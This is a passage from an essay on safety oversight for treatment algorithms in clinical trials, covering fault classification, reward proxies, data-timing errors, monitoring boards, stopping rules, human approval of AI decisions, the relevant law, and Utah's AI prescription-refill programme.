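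The fault seems to have been labeled green because the algorithm itself had worked. Algorithm fidelity covers only what the algorithm controls or causes, so its engineers only had to record whom the fault had affected, and green is the class for faults that need recording. The scheme is sensible as a to-do list for one team, but it is a poor measure of what happened to participants whenever the fault is in another team's component. The label did no harm here. Staff noticed the missing prompts and called both teams, who treated the fault as something to fix.

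A label matters more if it decides who gets woken up, or what goes to a review board. The better approach is to classify each fault by its effect on participants first, and only then decide which team has to act:

| Fault | Team's class | Class by effect on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Server down, stored schedule used (Oralytics) | Yellow | Yellow |
| Blank schedules (Oralytics) | Green | Red |
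| One person given another's treatment (MiWaves) | Yellow | Red |
| Messages outside the 70 days (Oralytics) | None published | Red |

The blank schedules also failed to trigger the fallback. The phone was supposed to use its stored schedule if no new one arrived, but a new one did arrive, and it was empty. A fallback only helps if something detects the failure, and the most dangerous failures look like ordinary output. Software could easily have rejected the empty schedule, though. Every decision in Oralytics had at least a 20% chance of a prompt, so for someone with 35 days (70 decisions) left, the chance of a genuine schedule with no prompts is at most 0.8^70, or about one in six million.

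### When nothing is broken

All of these alarms detect broken software, so none goes off when an algorithm correctly follows a flawed design. Trella and colleagues state that their yellow class covers technical failures such as malformed data, but not logical ones such as a bad starting guess.

The app in the LowSalt4Life 2 trial helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt, and can send a reminder when they arrive at a grocery shop or restaurant. The app can't automatically measure whether someone then buys low-salt food, so the algorithm's reward is whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*).

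Early in the trial, app use is a reasonable stand-in for whether the app is helping. By the last month, someone may have learned which foods to choose and no longer need the app. The algorithm will count that success as a failure and send fewer reminders than it should. The designers accepted this because people tire of reminders anyway. That seems fine, since the mistake leads to people being left alone more.

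MiWaves has a similar reward, a score from 0 to 3 for engagement with the app, based on the assumption that people who engage more will use less cannabis. Here the opposite mistake is possible. The algorithm would record high scores for someone who fills in every report and reads every suggestion but smokes as much as before, even though its software was working correctly.

Someone has to compare the reward with the outcome that matters while the trial is still running. MiWaves participants reported their cannabis use every day, so a statistician could have checked each week whether engagement and cannabis use were moving in opposite directions. In LowSalt4Life 2 the comparison has to wait for lab measurements, and in HeartSteps it took even longer. The second version of HeartSteps used the number of steps in the half hour after a suggestion as its reward. For the third, the team is switching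 to how people feel about being active, because newer research suggests that this predicts lasting change better.

Software can also work as designed and still send prompts at the wrong time. At the start of Oralytics, participants reported when they usually brushed, and their prompt times were fixed accordingly. Gullapalli and colleagues later examined the 1,808 occasions with both a prompt and a brushing session, and found that in 48% of them the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, it came an average of 2.2 hours before brushing. The dashboard counted all of these prompts as delivered.

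The algorithm will also have underestimated the effect of well-timed prompts, because a prompt that arrives after the brushing it was meant to improve can't have improved it. If half the prompts arrive late and do nothing, the measured effect is about half the true one.

The team has since developed a method that learns each person's brushing times and keeps updating them. Gullapalli and colleagues say an ongoing randomised trial is using it, and that early results on timing agree with their simulations. The trial is presumably the second phase of Oralytics, once planned for spring 2025. Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, describes 230 adults and a comparison with ordinary brushing instruction. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives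 a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027, so it will be some time before there are results on whether the coaching works.

### A hidden error in how time is recorded

Mistakes about time are more serious with drugs, and a simulated trial published this year shows how they can go unnoticed. Hospital data are recorded at irregular times. A nurse may check a patient's blood sugar twice in ten minutes and then not for three hours. Researchers usually group these records into equal blocks of time before training algorithms on them.

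Suppose a nurse measures a blood sugar of 15 mmol/L at 9:40 and increases the insulin at 9:50. If the records are divided into four-hour blocks, the usual method treats the increase as a response to the readings before 8:00. The reading of 15 falls into the next block, so it looks like a result of the extra insulin. An algorithm trained on enough of these records could learn that insulin raises blood sugar. Averaging the readings in a block can also hide dangerous ones. A dangerous low of 3 and a high of 12 average 7.5, which is a healthy level.

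Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined real intensive care records. When a blood sugar reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block of time, the order of cause and effect was reversed more than 70% of the time. The researchers then used the diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts, in which a simulated clinician treated 30 virtual patients at irregular intervals. They trained three kinds of algorithm on the resulting data, either as recorded or after resampling it into blocks of time.

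With four-hour blocks, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than algorithms trained on the untidied data. The standard check on historical data missed this, and when run on the tidied data it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved.

These were virtual patients, and their intervals were drawn at random instead of following the patient's condition, so the effect in a hospital could be quite different in size. The algorithms also learned everything beforehand, not during a trial. But tidying data in this way is common. Of 50 published healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had done it, 45 had checked their algorithms only against historical records, and three had tested them on patients. A review board that reads "outperformed clinicians on historical data" in a protocol should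 ask whether the test data was tidied in the same way as the training data. If so, the result is very weak evidence of safety.

Different safeguards therefore deal with different errors:

| What is wrong | Example | What is likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Blank schedules | Alarms, a dashboard, a rehearsal at full enrolment |
| The reward | Opening an app instead of eating less salt | Outside review of the reward; comparing it with health outcomes during the trial |
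| The model of time | Four-hour blocks; fixed brushing times | Simulation with realistic timing; a pilot that checks when treatments arrive |

Action limits restrict the damage from all of these problems, though they don't detect any of them. They are the most important safeguard for a risky treatment because they are the only one that still works when nobody has foreseen the problem.

### What a safety monitoring board can see

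In a conventional trial, the safety monitoring board is the final safeguard for participants. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded Oralytics and MiWaves, requires a safety monitoring plan for every clinical trial it supports, but generally requires a board only for larger or riskier ones. Boards commonly meet every few months to once a year to review tables of adverse events and outcomes for each arm.

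A monitoring board that meets every six months suits a trial of a drug that stays the same. The Oralytics algorithm updated its policy roughly 40 times in ten months, and each participant took part for only ten weeks, so a person could join, have a bad experience and leave between two meetings. MiWaves updated daily and was over in three months, so such a board might never have met while anyone was taking part.

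The usual tables also average results over the whole arm. This combines results from week 3's policy with those from week 30's, so good later results can mask harm from an early policy. A single-arm trial like Oralytics has no comparison group, so the board can't easily tell whether participants are worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Meeting every week isn't realistic, and it would tempt the board to react to noise. A better arrangement is for the board to agree before the trial on what it wants to see and what would make it meet early. Beyond the usual tables, that should include:

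- how often the algorithm chose each treatment in each kind of situation, and how this has changed since the last meeting;
- every fault that changed what a participant received, whichever component caused it;
- the reward set against the health outcome it stands in for;
- results for the groups that the starting data covered poorly.

At least one member needs to be able to read such a report critically, and someone outside the algorithm's own team should prepare it.

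Trial staff have to keep watch between meetings, but showing them everything could bias the trial. The algorithm's current odds of assigning each treatment are in effect an interim result. A doctor who sees that the program now gives drug A 80% of the time knows that drug A is doing better, and may start treating or assessing patients differently. Trials normally keep interim results from investigators for this reason. Staff can do most of their safety work with less information, such as each patient's actual treatments and an alarm when something is out of range.

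### What has to be reported

Reporting rules developed around drugs and devices that hurt people, and they use two main concepts. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. An unanticipated problem is broader because it can include events in which nobody was hurt. US government guidance on the Common Rule defines it as something unexpected, at least possibly related to the research, that suggests a greater risk of harm than previously recognised.

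Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems to the review board. If the study tests a drug under FDA rules, the sponsor has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. In device studies, the investigator has ten working days to report an unanticipated serious effect to the sponsor and the board.

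The blank schedules in Oralytics were a departure from the protocol, which most boards want logged. By these definitions, they were not an adverse event, because nobody fell ill, and probably not an unanticipated problem either. If the same fault left people with Parkinson's disease without levodopa until noon, it would be an unanticipated problem even if nobody had a fall.

The messages sent outside the 70 days are harder to classify. They hurt nobody, but they were research procedures outside the agreed period, and a review board would reasonably want to know about them.

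Participants are least protected when an error is a near miss. If an insulin program orders a dangerous dose at 3 a.m. and the wearer happens to be awake and eats something, there is no medical event to report. A conscientious team would still recognise an unanticipated problem, but it has to make that judgement itself. EU device law is clearer because it requires sponsors to report any device deficiency that might have led to a serious adverse event if circumstances had been less fortunate. Trials elsewhere could adopt that wording voluntarily.

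Serious event forms typically ask what treatment the patient received before the event, but an algorithm can harm someone by withholding treatment. The forms should also have staff record what the algorithm chose in the preceding hours or days, including every time it chose to withhold treatment, and what data it had at the time.

### When to stop

Most trials have rules for stopping if too many people come to harm. When harms are rare and the algorithm's policy is changing, counting harms alone is far too slow. At the earlier invented rate of one dangerous fall in blood sugar per 1,000 nights, a team running a trial with 50 people would expect 1.5 such falls in 30 nights (1,500 person-nights). If the team pauses the trial at five or more falls, a safe algorithm would trigger a pause by chance about 2% of the time. An algorithm that raises the risk by half would trigger one within the month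 only 8% of the time.

Warning signs are much more common than injuries. If a sensor reading below 3 mmol/L, low enough to be a concern in itself, occurs on one night in 20, the team expects 75 such nights in the month and can pause at 95. A safe algorithm would reach 95 about 1% of the time, and one that made low readings 50% more frequent would reach it about 96% of the time. These figures assume that nights are independent, which isn't quite true because some people are much more prone to low readings than others, so a real rule would need a correction. Even so, a rule that counts low readings detects an unsafe algorithm much better than one that counts injuries.

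The response can be graded too, and the protocol should settle in advance who may do what:

| Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One person's data are missing, or a treatment breaks a limit | That person moves to the fallback | The software, immediately |
| Someone gets another person's treatment, or a limit turns out not to work | Everyone moves to the fallback | Named staff on call, within the hour |
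| Warning signs pass the agreed number | Everyone moves to the fallback; the safety monitoring board meets | Named staff, then the board within days |
| The evidence shows that participants are worse off | The trial ends | The sponsor, on the board's advice |

Under US device rules, a sponsor that finds an unreasonable risk to participants must end the affected part of the study within five working days of reaching that conclusion and within 15 working days of first hearing about the problem. An insulin program that adjusts the flow every five minutes would make about 6,000 adjustments in those three weeks. These deadlines are reasonable for ending a study but far too long for switching off a pump, so a protocol needs its own shorter deadlines for moving participants to the fallback.

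The people on call also need permission to pause a trial when they might be wrong. An engineer who must get three signatures before pausing a trial at night will wait until she is sure. An unnecessary pause does almost no harm in a toothbrushing trial. In an insulin trial, it returns people to a treatment they used safely before, provided they still have the supplies and remember how to use them.

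Stopping the algorithm doesn't always stop the treatment. In Oralytics, each phone held a schedule for the rest of the person's trial, which is why the two outages did so little harm. It also meant that switching off the server would have left everyone's prompts running, possibly for weeks. A trial that stores treatments on the patient's device needs a stop signal that reaches the device, and an expiry date on the stored schedule in case the signal doesn't get through. For a drug, the schedule should expire after a day or two, and the patient needs to know what to take when it does.

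## When must a person make the decision?

Switching everyone to a fallback limits the damage after an algorithm has begun to go wrong. Having a person make or approve each decision before it affects the participant might seem safer. Whether participants are owed that depends on what the person would do, because "human in the loop" covers four different jobs.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
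|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case authorisation | Approves each treatment before it takes effect | The opening stage of Utah's programme for AI prescription refills |
| Override | Can cancel or change a treatment, which goes ahead if nobody acts | The Parkinson's trial in Jerusalem, where a neurologist could overrule the app |
| Later review | Reads what the algorithm did and steps in afterwards | The trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot |
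| Limits only | Sets bounds in advance and doesn't look at individual choices | Automated insulin overnight |

Trials often combine these. Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, set limits on the odds of a prompt and had staff do a daily check, which is a form of later review.

On the A0 to A4 autonomy scale, case-by-case authorisation is A2 and the other three arrangements are all A3 or above, but the differences among those three matter a great deal to the participant. An override protects a participant only if someone can notice a mistake and act on it before it does harm. A neurologist who sees a strange levodopa schedule at breakfast can cancel the noon dose, but nobody can cancel a 3 a.m. insulin dose if the wearer is asleep and the clinic is shut.

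### Arguments for and against approving every decision

One argument for having a clinician sign off each treatment is accountability, because the clinician has to be able to justify it. Holding that clinician responsible is simpler than working out which of several teams introduced a fault, although a trial can assign responsibility in other ways, as an earlier section showed.

A stronger argument is that a clinician may know things the algorithm does not, such as that the patient has a fever, has just lost a job or never takes the evening tablet. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) relied on this argument in a letter opposing AI refills. It said that every refill calls for a fresh look at side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for years. But the argument applies only if the approver has such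 extra information, because a doctor who reads only the form the algorithm read can add a second opinion but no context.

Another argument is that, out of respect for sick people, someone who can understand their situation should decide. This has some force for decisions such as stopping chemotherapy. For most trial decisions, it seems to support asking the participant more than asking a doctor the participant never meets.

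Requiring human approval has drawbacks. Some decisions come too often for anyone to approve, and approval can become a reflex. Clinicians also differ, so two similar participants may get different treatment depending on who is on duty. This inconsistency makes the trial's results harder to interpret. If doctors overrule the algorithm mainly for the sickest people, the trial tests a mixture of algorithm and doctor, and a learning algorithm gets a distorted picture of how sick people respond. These problems justify recording every override, but not forbidding overrides.

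In a hypothetical trial, an algorithm makes 1,000 treatment choices, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer must approve each one. The reviewer catches half of the wrong choices, which spares ten people a bad treatment, but also rejects 3% of the 980 good ones, so about 29 people lose a treatment that was right for them. Approval is then worthwhile only if a bad treatment does at least roughly three times as much harm as losing a good one. A drug with dangerous side effects easily meets that condition, but a toothbrushing message does not.

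### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the number everything hangs on, and most experiments give discouraging estimates.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, from 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, which supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

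Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 23 points.

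Other work points the same way:

- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what they managed without help. It adds that showing the reasons for an AI's answer doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.
- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that chatbot diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased answers wiped out much of the gain.

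Human approval worked better in the experiment closest to the treatment decisions considered here. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put doctors in a mock intensive care unit with an AI that recommended fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis. The doctors rejected most of the recommendations that the researchers had made unsafe. They were specialists with the patient (a mannequin) in front of them, and they could compare the recommended dose with their own plan, so they had the context that makes approval a useful check.

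All of these were simulations, and the planted errors were far more common than errors from a decent system would be. Rarer errors could be easier or harder to catch, but they are probably harder, since a reviewer who has agreed with the last 300 suggestions has little reason to look closely at the next.

A trial that relies on clinicians to approve the algorithm's choices should therefore test how well they do it. Clinicians can write down their own decision before seeing the algorithm's. Staff can also add known bad choices to the queue, with a block that stops them from reaching a patient. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the true rate is probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths. That gives the review board an estimate to weigh, which it would not get from a protocol that only promises "a physician will review all outputs".

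### Insulin, where approval would defeat the purpose

The bionic pancreas is an insulin pump whose program uses glucose sensor readings to set a dose every five minutes. The wearer enters their body weight at the start, and the program then adapts to them. At meals, the wearer enters only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller for them. They don't count carbohydrates or confirm doses.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) reports the device's pivotal trial, the one meant to support approval. For 13 weeks, 219 people aged six and over used the device with insulin, while 107 kept their usual insulin treatment and wore a glucose sensor. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Time spent at dangerously low blood sugar was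 about the same in both groups.

The device group had 17.7 severe lows (episodes of low blood sugar in which the person needed someone else's help) per 100 person-years, against 10.8 in the other group, or roughly ten events and three. If the device made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so the trial neither shows extra danger nor rules it out. The most common problem was high blood sugar, usually because the tube or needle delivering the insulin had failed.

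Requiring participants to approve each of the algorithm's decisions would have meant a request every five minutes, day and night. That is 288 decisions a day, or about 26,000 per person over the trial. At five seconds each, they would take only 24 minutes a day, but they would interrupt sleep all night. The device exists to relieve people of that work, and waking participants to approve 0.1 units would make the trial worse for them and probably more dangerous.

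The FDA cleared the bionic pancreas in 2023. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 319 adults to a different automated system or their usual insulin for 13 weeks. HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with the system and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it, with one episode of severe low blood sugar in the automated group. A Cambridge team has developed a fully automated system that doesn't require users to announce meals. In a small crossover trial by Daly and colleagues (2023), 26 adults with type 2 diabetes had glucose in the target range 66% of the time with this system, against 32% on standard insulin.

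*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* advises against fully autonomous action for critical tasks. That is sensible for the trial paperwork the review covers, but it can't be a general rule, because dosing insulin is a critical task that people do badly by hand.

### Pain therapy, where somebody had time to check

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which an algorithm rationed therapists' limited time. The trial enrolled 278 patients with chronic back pain from the US veterans' health system and offered them all ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. The 110 patients in the comparison group were offered ten 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. For the other 168, a learning algorithm chose each week between a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and a recorded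 message from the therapist, based on what patients reported in daily automated phone calls.

After three months, patients whose treatment the algorithm chose did at least as well as the other patients on a scale of how much back pain limits daily life. After six months, 37% of them had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 19% of the others. Their treatment took less than half as much therapist time.

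The algorithm made one decision per patient per week, so a therapist could have approved the decisions for a whole caseload in the time of one call. But requiring approval would have threatened the saving in therapist time, because a therapist who feels sorry for every patient will give them all the long call.

The main concern here is undertreatment. A patient who was becoming depressed might have received a recorded message in the week she most needed a conversation, and better average results don't rule this out. An approver who reviewed only the riskiest choices, such as a second recorded message in a row for someone reporting worse pain, would add protection with little extra work.

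### Therabot, where staff read the messages

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that writes its own replies. For four weeks, the trial gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, while 104 others waited. Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 on the waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who get any kind of attention tend to improve more than people who get none.

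Nobody approved the chatbot's replies before participants saw them. Staff read the messages afterwards and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety, for instance after someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it had given medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people given the chatbot. Later review was a reasonable choice because approving each reply first would have made conversation impossible, but it was also risky because a suicidal person may need help before the next staff shift.

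The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with the staff who read its messages. Sullivan argues that autonomy is a property of the whole deployed system, not of the model, and Therabot illustrates this. A company that released the same chatbot without those staff would be offering something the trial never tested. Reading a random tenth of the messages wouldn't come close to replacing full review, because staff would expect to find only one or two of the 15 safety concerns unless an automatic alarm flagged the rest.

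### What the law requires

EU data protection law, UK data protection law and the AI Act all require some way to reach a person, but none of them requires a person to authorise each treatment.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. Choosing an insulin dose plainly has significant effects, sending a reminder to brush one's teeth almost certainly doesn't, and deciding how much therapy a person in pain receives probably does. There are exceptions for contracts, laws that authorise the decision, and explicit consent. For decisions that use health data, the exceptions are in practice limited to explicit consent or a law passed for reasons of substantial public interest.

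Many European sponsors don't rely on consent as their legal ground for processing trial data, and data protection authorities treat consent to take part in a trial as a separate matter. A sponsor whose algorithm makes significant decisions alone will therefore usually need participants' explicit consent to that as well. Participants who give it keep the right to reach a human, put their case and contest the decision, so the law requires something like an override on request.

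A sponsor can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the algorithm's decisions as a formality. European regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the person using it relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, Article 22 may still apply to a sponsor if the doctor accepts every suggested dose.

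The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new Articles 22A to 22D took effect in February 2026. Most significant automated decisions are now lawful if people are told about them, can contest them and can obtain human intervention. Decisions based on health data keep roughly the old restrictions, so the change makes little difference to trials of treatment algorithms. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

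Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, but it applies to medical devices only from August 2028. Systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for signs of trouble, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so dose limits and a stop button could be enough for an insulin pump. Good Clinical Practice is similarly flexible about how closely an investigator oversees dose changes in a drug trial.

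### Utah's prescribing programme

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), US state and federal law doesn't allow software to handle prescriptions, but Utah has waived its own rules for selected companies and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The first company was Doctronic, whose program renews existing prescriptions for around 190 common drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about symptoms and other medicines. The program may not start a drug, change a dose or touch controlled substances. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, moves through three of the four arrangements in turn:

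| Phase | Patients | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | A physician reviews every renewal afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. The state has since tightened the requirements for moving to phase two. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the list no longer includes two drugs, one of which is the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

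Other companies have followed. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and must show more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two companies. Nolla Health is allowed to diagnose and treat mild acne. Because this involves starting new treatment, two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage.

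Starting with full approval and relaxing it on evidence is a good design, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. If 1,250 reviewed renewals contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 400. Agreement is also a doubtful measure if the physician sees the program's answer first, since the mammogram experiment shows that people readily agree with a wrong one. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office asks companies to publish the disagreement rate next to the rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other, which helps a little. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the two rates were about equal for Doctronic and that the program erred towards caution.

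Sampling in phase three can find recurring faults, but it does almost nothing for the individual patient. An isolated error has a 5–10% chance of being in the sample. A fault that recurs in 50 renewals has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once, even if only 5% of renewals are sampled.

The medical board heard about the agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer for phase one, but the board was objecting mainly to the later phases. About three months after launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence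 of benefit yet.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that an expiring prescription is often what brings a patient in for a check-up. It also noted that there was little evidence from before launch and no plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun a third-party evaluation. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objected that companies define their own benchmarks and deploy first. The state answers that the benchmarks need its approval.

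A physician's name appears on every refill, including those no physician has looked at. The agreement protects that physician from state discipline for simply being the named prescriber. In phase three, the name means only that a person set up the protocol, as in the limits-only arrangement, but a patient reading the label could easily think a physician had reviewed the refill.

### Are Utah's patients research participants?

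The state doesn't treat these people as trial participants. It calls them patients, users or consumers in its documents, and its published steps for approval include clinical reviewers, a product demonstration and an insurance policy, but no review board. The slides for the medical board list a "clinical trial framework" as one of several long-term options for regulating medical AI, which implies that the present programme isn't a clinical trial.

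Yet it looks a lot like research and fits the Common Rule's definition fairly easily. It has phases, benchmarks and a final report. The office writes, "The main reason we build these agreements is to gather evidence," and that evidence is meant to guide changes in the law for everyone.

The definition alone doesn't bind a private company like Doctronic, though the FDA's rules could apply if the software is a medical device under investigation. *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*, from the University of Illinois College of Law, summarises an article in which Gerke, Parikh and Cohen question the company's failure to seek FDA authorisation. If the FDA doesn't intervene, it remains unsettled whether its rules apply.

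Patients get some of the protections that trial participants would get. They receive notice, consent to take part, learn that they are dealing with AI, and keep their right to sue. They don't get a review board's approval before the start, or a safety monitoring board. The contract's disclosures cover data use and complaints but not the foreseeable risks of a wrong renewal. These gaps matter little in phase one, when a physician approves everything. They matter from phase two, which would be the natural point to require a review board's approval, whatever the state calls the patients.

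### Written permission for each action

Liu and Liu propose an autonomy safety case to support their automation scope of practice, the written record of what a system may do and when. The safety case sets out the evidence that the system can take the permitted actions safely in its setting, and the risks that remain. If a condition the safety case relies on fails, the system should withhold the action, drop to a lower level of autonomy or stop.

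For an invented trial of overnight insulin, the two documents might come down to this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Raising or lowering background insulin between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. |
| Not permitted | Meal doses; changing its own limits |
| Conditions | A sensor reading less than ten minutes old; total dose below a cap; no illness reported |
| Evidence | Simulated patients; earlier trials; 200 supervised nights in a clinic |
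| Remaining risk | A sensor that reads high while the wearer sleeps |
| If a condition fails | Return to the person's usual background rate and sound an alarm |

The main advantage of writing down the algorithm's levels of autonomy is that a review board can challenge every line. Writing them down also makes the team notice that asking a person to confirm each treatment won't work at 3 a.m., when no one is likely to be available, so the lower level of autonomy has to be a safe fixed treatment.

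Liu and Liu made the proposal in a viewpoint article, and they acknowledge that their worked examples don't establish that any delegated action is safe. Nobody has yet tested whether different people would classify the same action alike, or how much work the documents take. Learning algorithms are also harder to assess because their policies change, so evidence about last month's policy is of little use in judging next month's. The safety case for such an algorithm has to rest mostly on the limits on its choices, and show that the worst permitted choice is tolerable in each situation.

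### What should decide

Whether a person must make the decision depends first on how severe the harm could be and whether it could be reversed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* places human review before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and regards a nominal check at the end as much less useful. If a single wrong choice could kill or maim and there is time for review, a person with relevant information should approve the choice. Examples are starting a new cancer drug and raising the dose of a drug that takes days to clear from the body.

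When an algorithm makes treatment decisions every five minutes, a person may be unable to approve each one. If errors are also dangerous, the trial needs tight limits, a fallback and strong earlier evidence. A team without these should go back to simulation or supervised sessions in a clinic, because the lack of time for a human check is as much a reason to delay the trial as to let the algorithm decide.

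The trial team should then decide, one action at a time, whether a person must still authorise each case, based on how often the algorithm errs compared with the people it would replace and how many of its errors those people would catch. A useful rule is to drop case-by-case authorisation only when reviewers' corrections no longer do more good than harm. The team can measure this if an independent panel judges the cases where reviewers and the algorithm disagree.

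| Decision | Worst plausible error | Time to check | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrushing message | Annoyance | Hours | Limits, with a regular look at totals |
| Weekly therapist time | A bad month untreated | Days | Limits, with approval of the riskiest choices |
| Chatbot reply | A missed suicide risk | Seconds | Instant alarm, plus staff reading everything |
| Overnight insulin | Death | Minutes, while asleep | Tight limits and a fallback, on strong evidence |
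| Levodopa timing | Hours of immobility, a fall | Up to a day | Doctor-approved windows, with an override |
| Renewing a stable prescription | Serious but usually slow harm | Days | Approval first, later review once the evidence is in |

A participant's power to refuse can justify looser oversight. Participants who can ignore a message, skip a suggested dose time or take off a pump act as a check on the algorithm, provided they are awake, well enough to judge and know what they would be giving up. Depression and confusion weaken that check, as does a doctor who makes refusal awkward.

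Participants can also refuse only the treatments they are offered. A patient in the pain trial could decline a phone call, but she couldn't overrule the algorithm's decision not to give her one, and she might never have known that a longer call was available. Where an algorithm can withhold care, participants need a way to ask for it and someone who can approve the request.

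## May the algorithm be changed while the trial runs, and what must be recorded?

People who oversee a treatment algorithm will sometimes find an error in the software. During the MiWaves trial, for example, the engineers discovered a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. A team that finds such an error can either fix it and finish the trial with a slightly different algorithm from the one it started with, or leave it alone and keep treating people with an algorithm it knows is faulty.

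### The case for leaving the algorithm alone

Trella and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm in a trial should be "autonomous", meaning that it should run from start to finish without major unplanned changes. (This is separate from the A0 to A4 scale, which covers who releases each treatment.) The US National Institutes of Health requires the teams it funds to register their trials publicly, and the algorithm is part of the registered treatment. If engineers rewrite it halfway through, other scientists can't tell exactly what the participants received and can't repeat it.

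Suppose a team reduces the penalty for prompting in week 10 of a 20-week trial, and average brushing then improves by five seconds. The new penalty may have caused the improvement, but the algorithm also had more data by then, and the people who joined later may have been more motivated. Nobody can separate these explanations afterwards. Gazi and colleagues therefore want teams to use simulated participants to make design decisions between trials, not during them.

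Participants have their own reasons to want few changes, since a hurried correction can introduce a new fault. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a half-tested update that gets into a live trial and makes the algorithm skip treatments whenever sensor data are missing. Staff who adjust an algorithm because early results look disappointing are also likely to be reacting to random variation.

These are good arguments against improving the algorithm mid-trial, but weak ones against fixing errors in it. Ghosh and colleagues write that trials typically prohibit any change to the algorithm's logic after launch, but later describe how the MiWaves engineers corrected the time-of-day error, tested the new version and released it while the study was running. The two passages are consistent only if some changes count as following the trial's plan.

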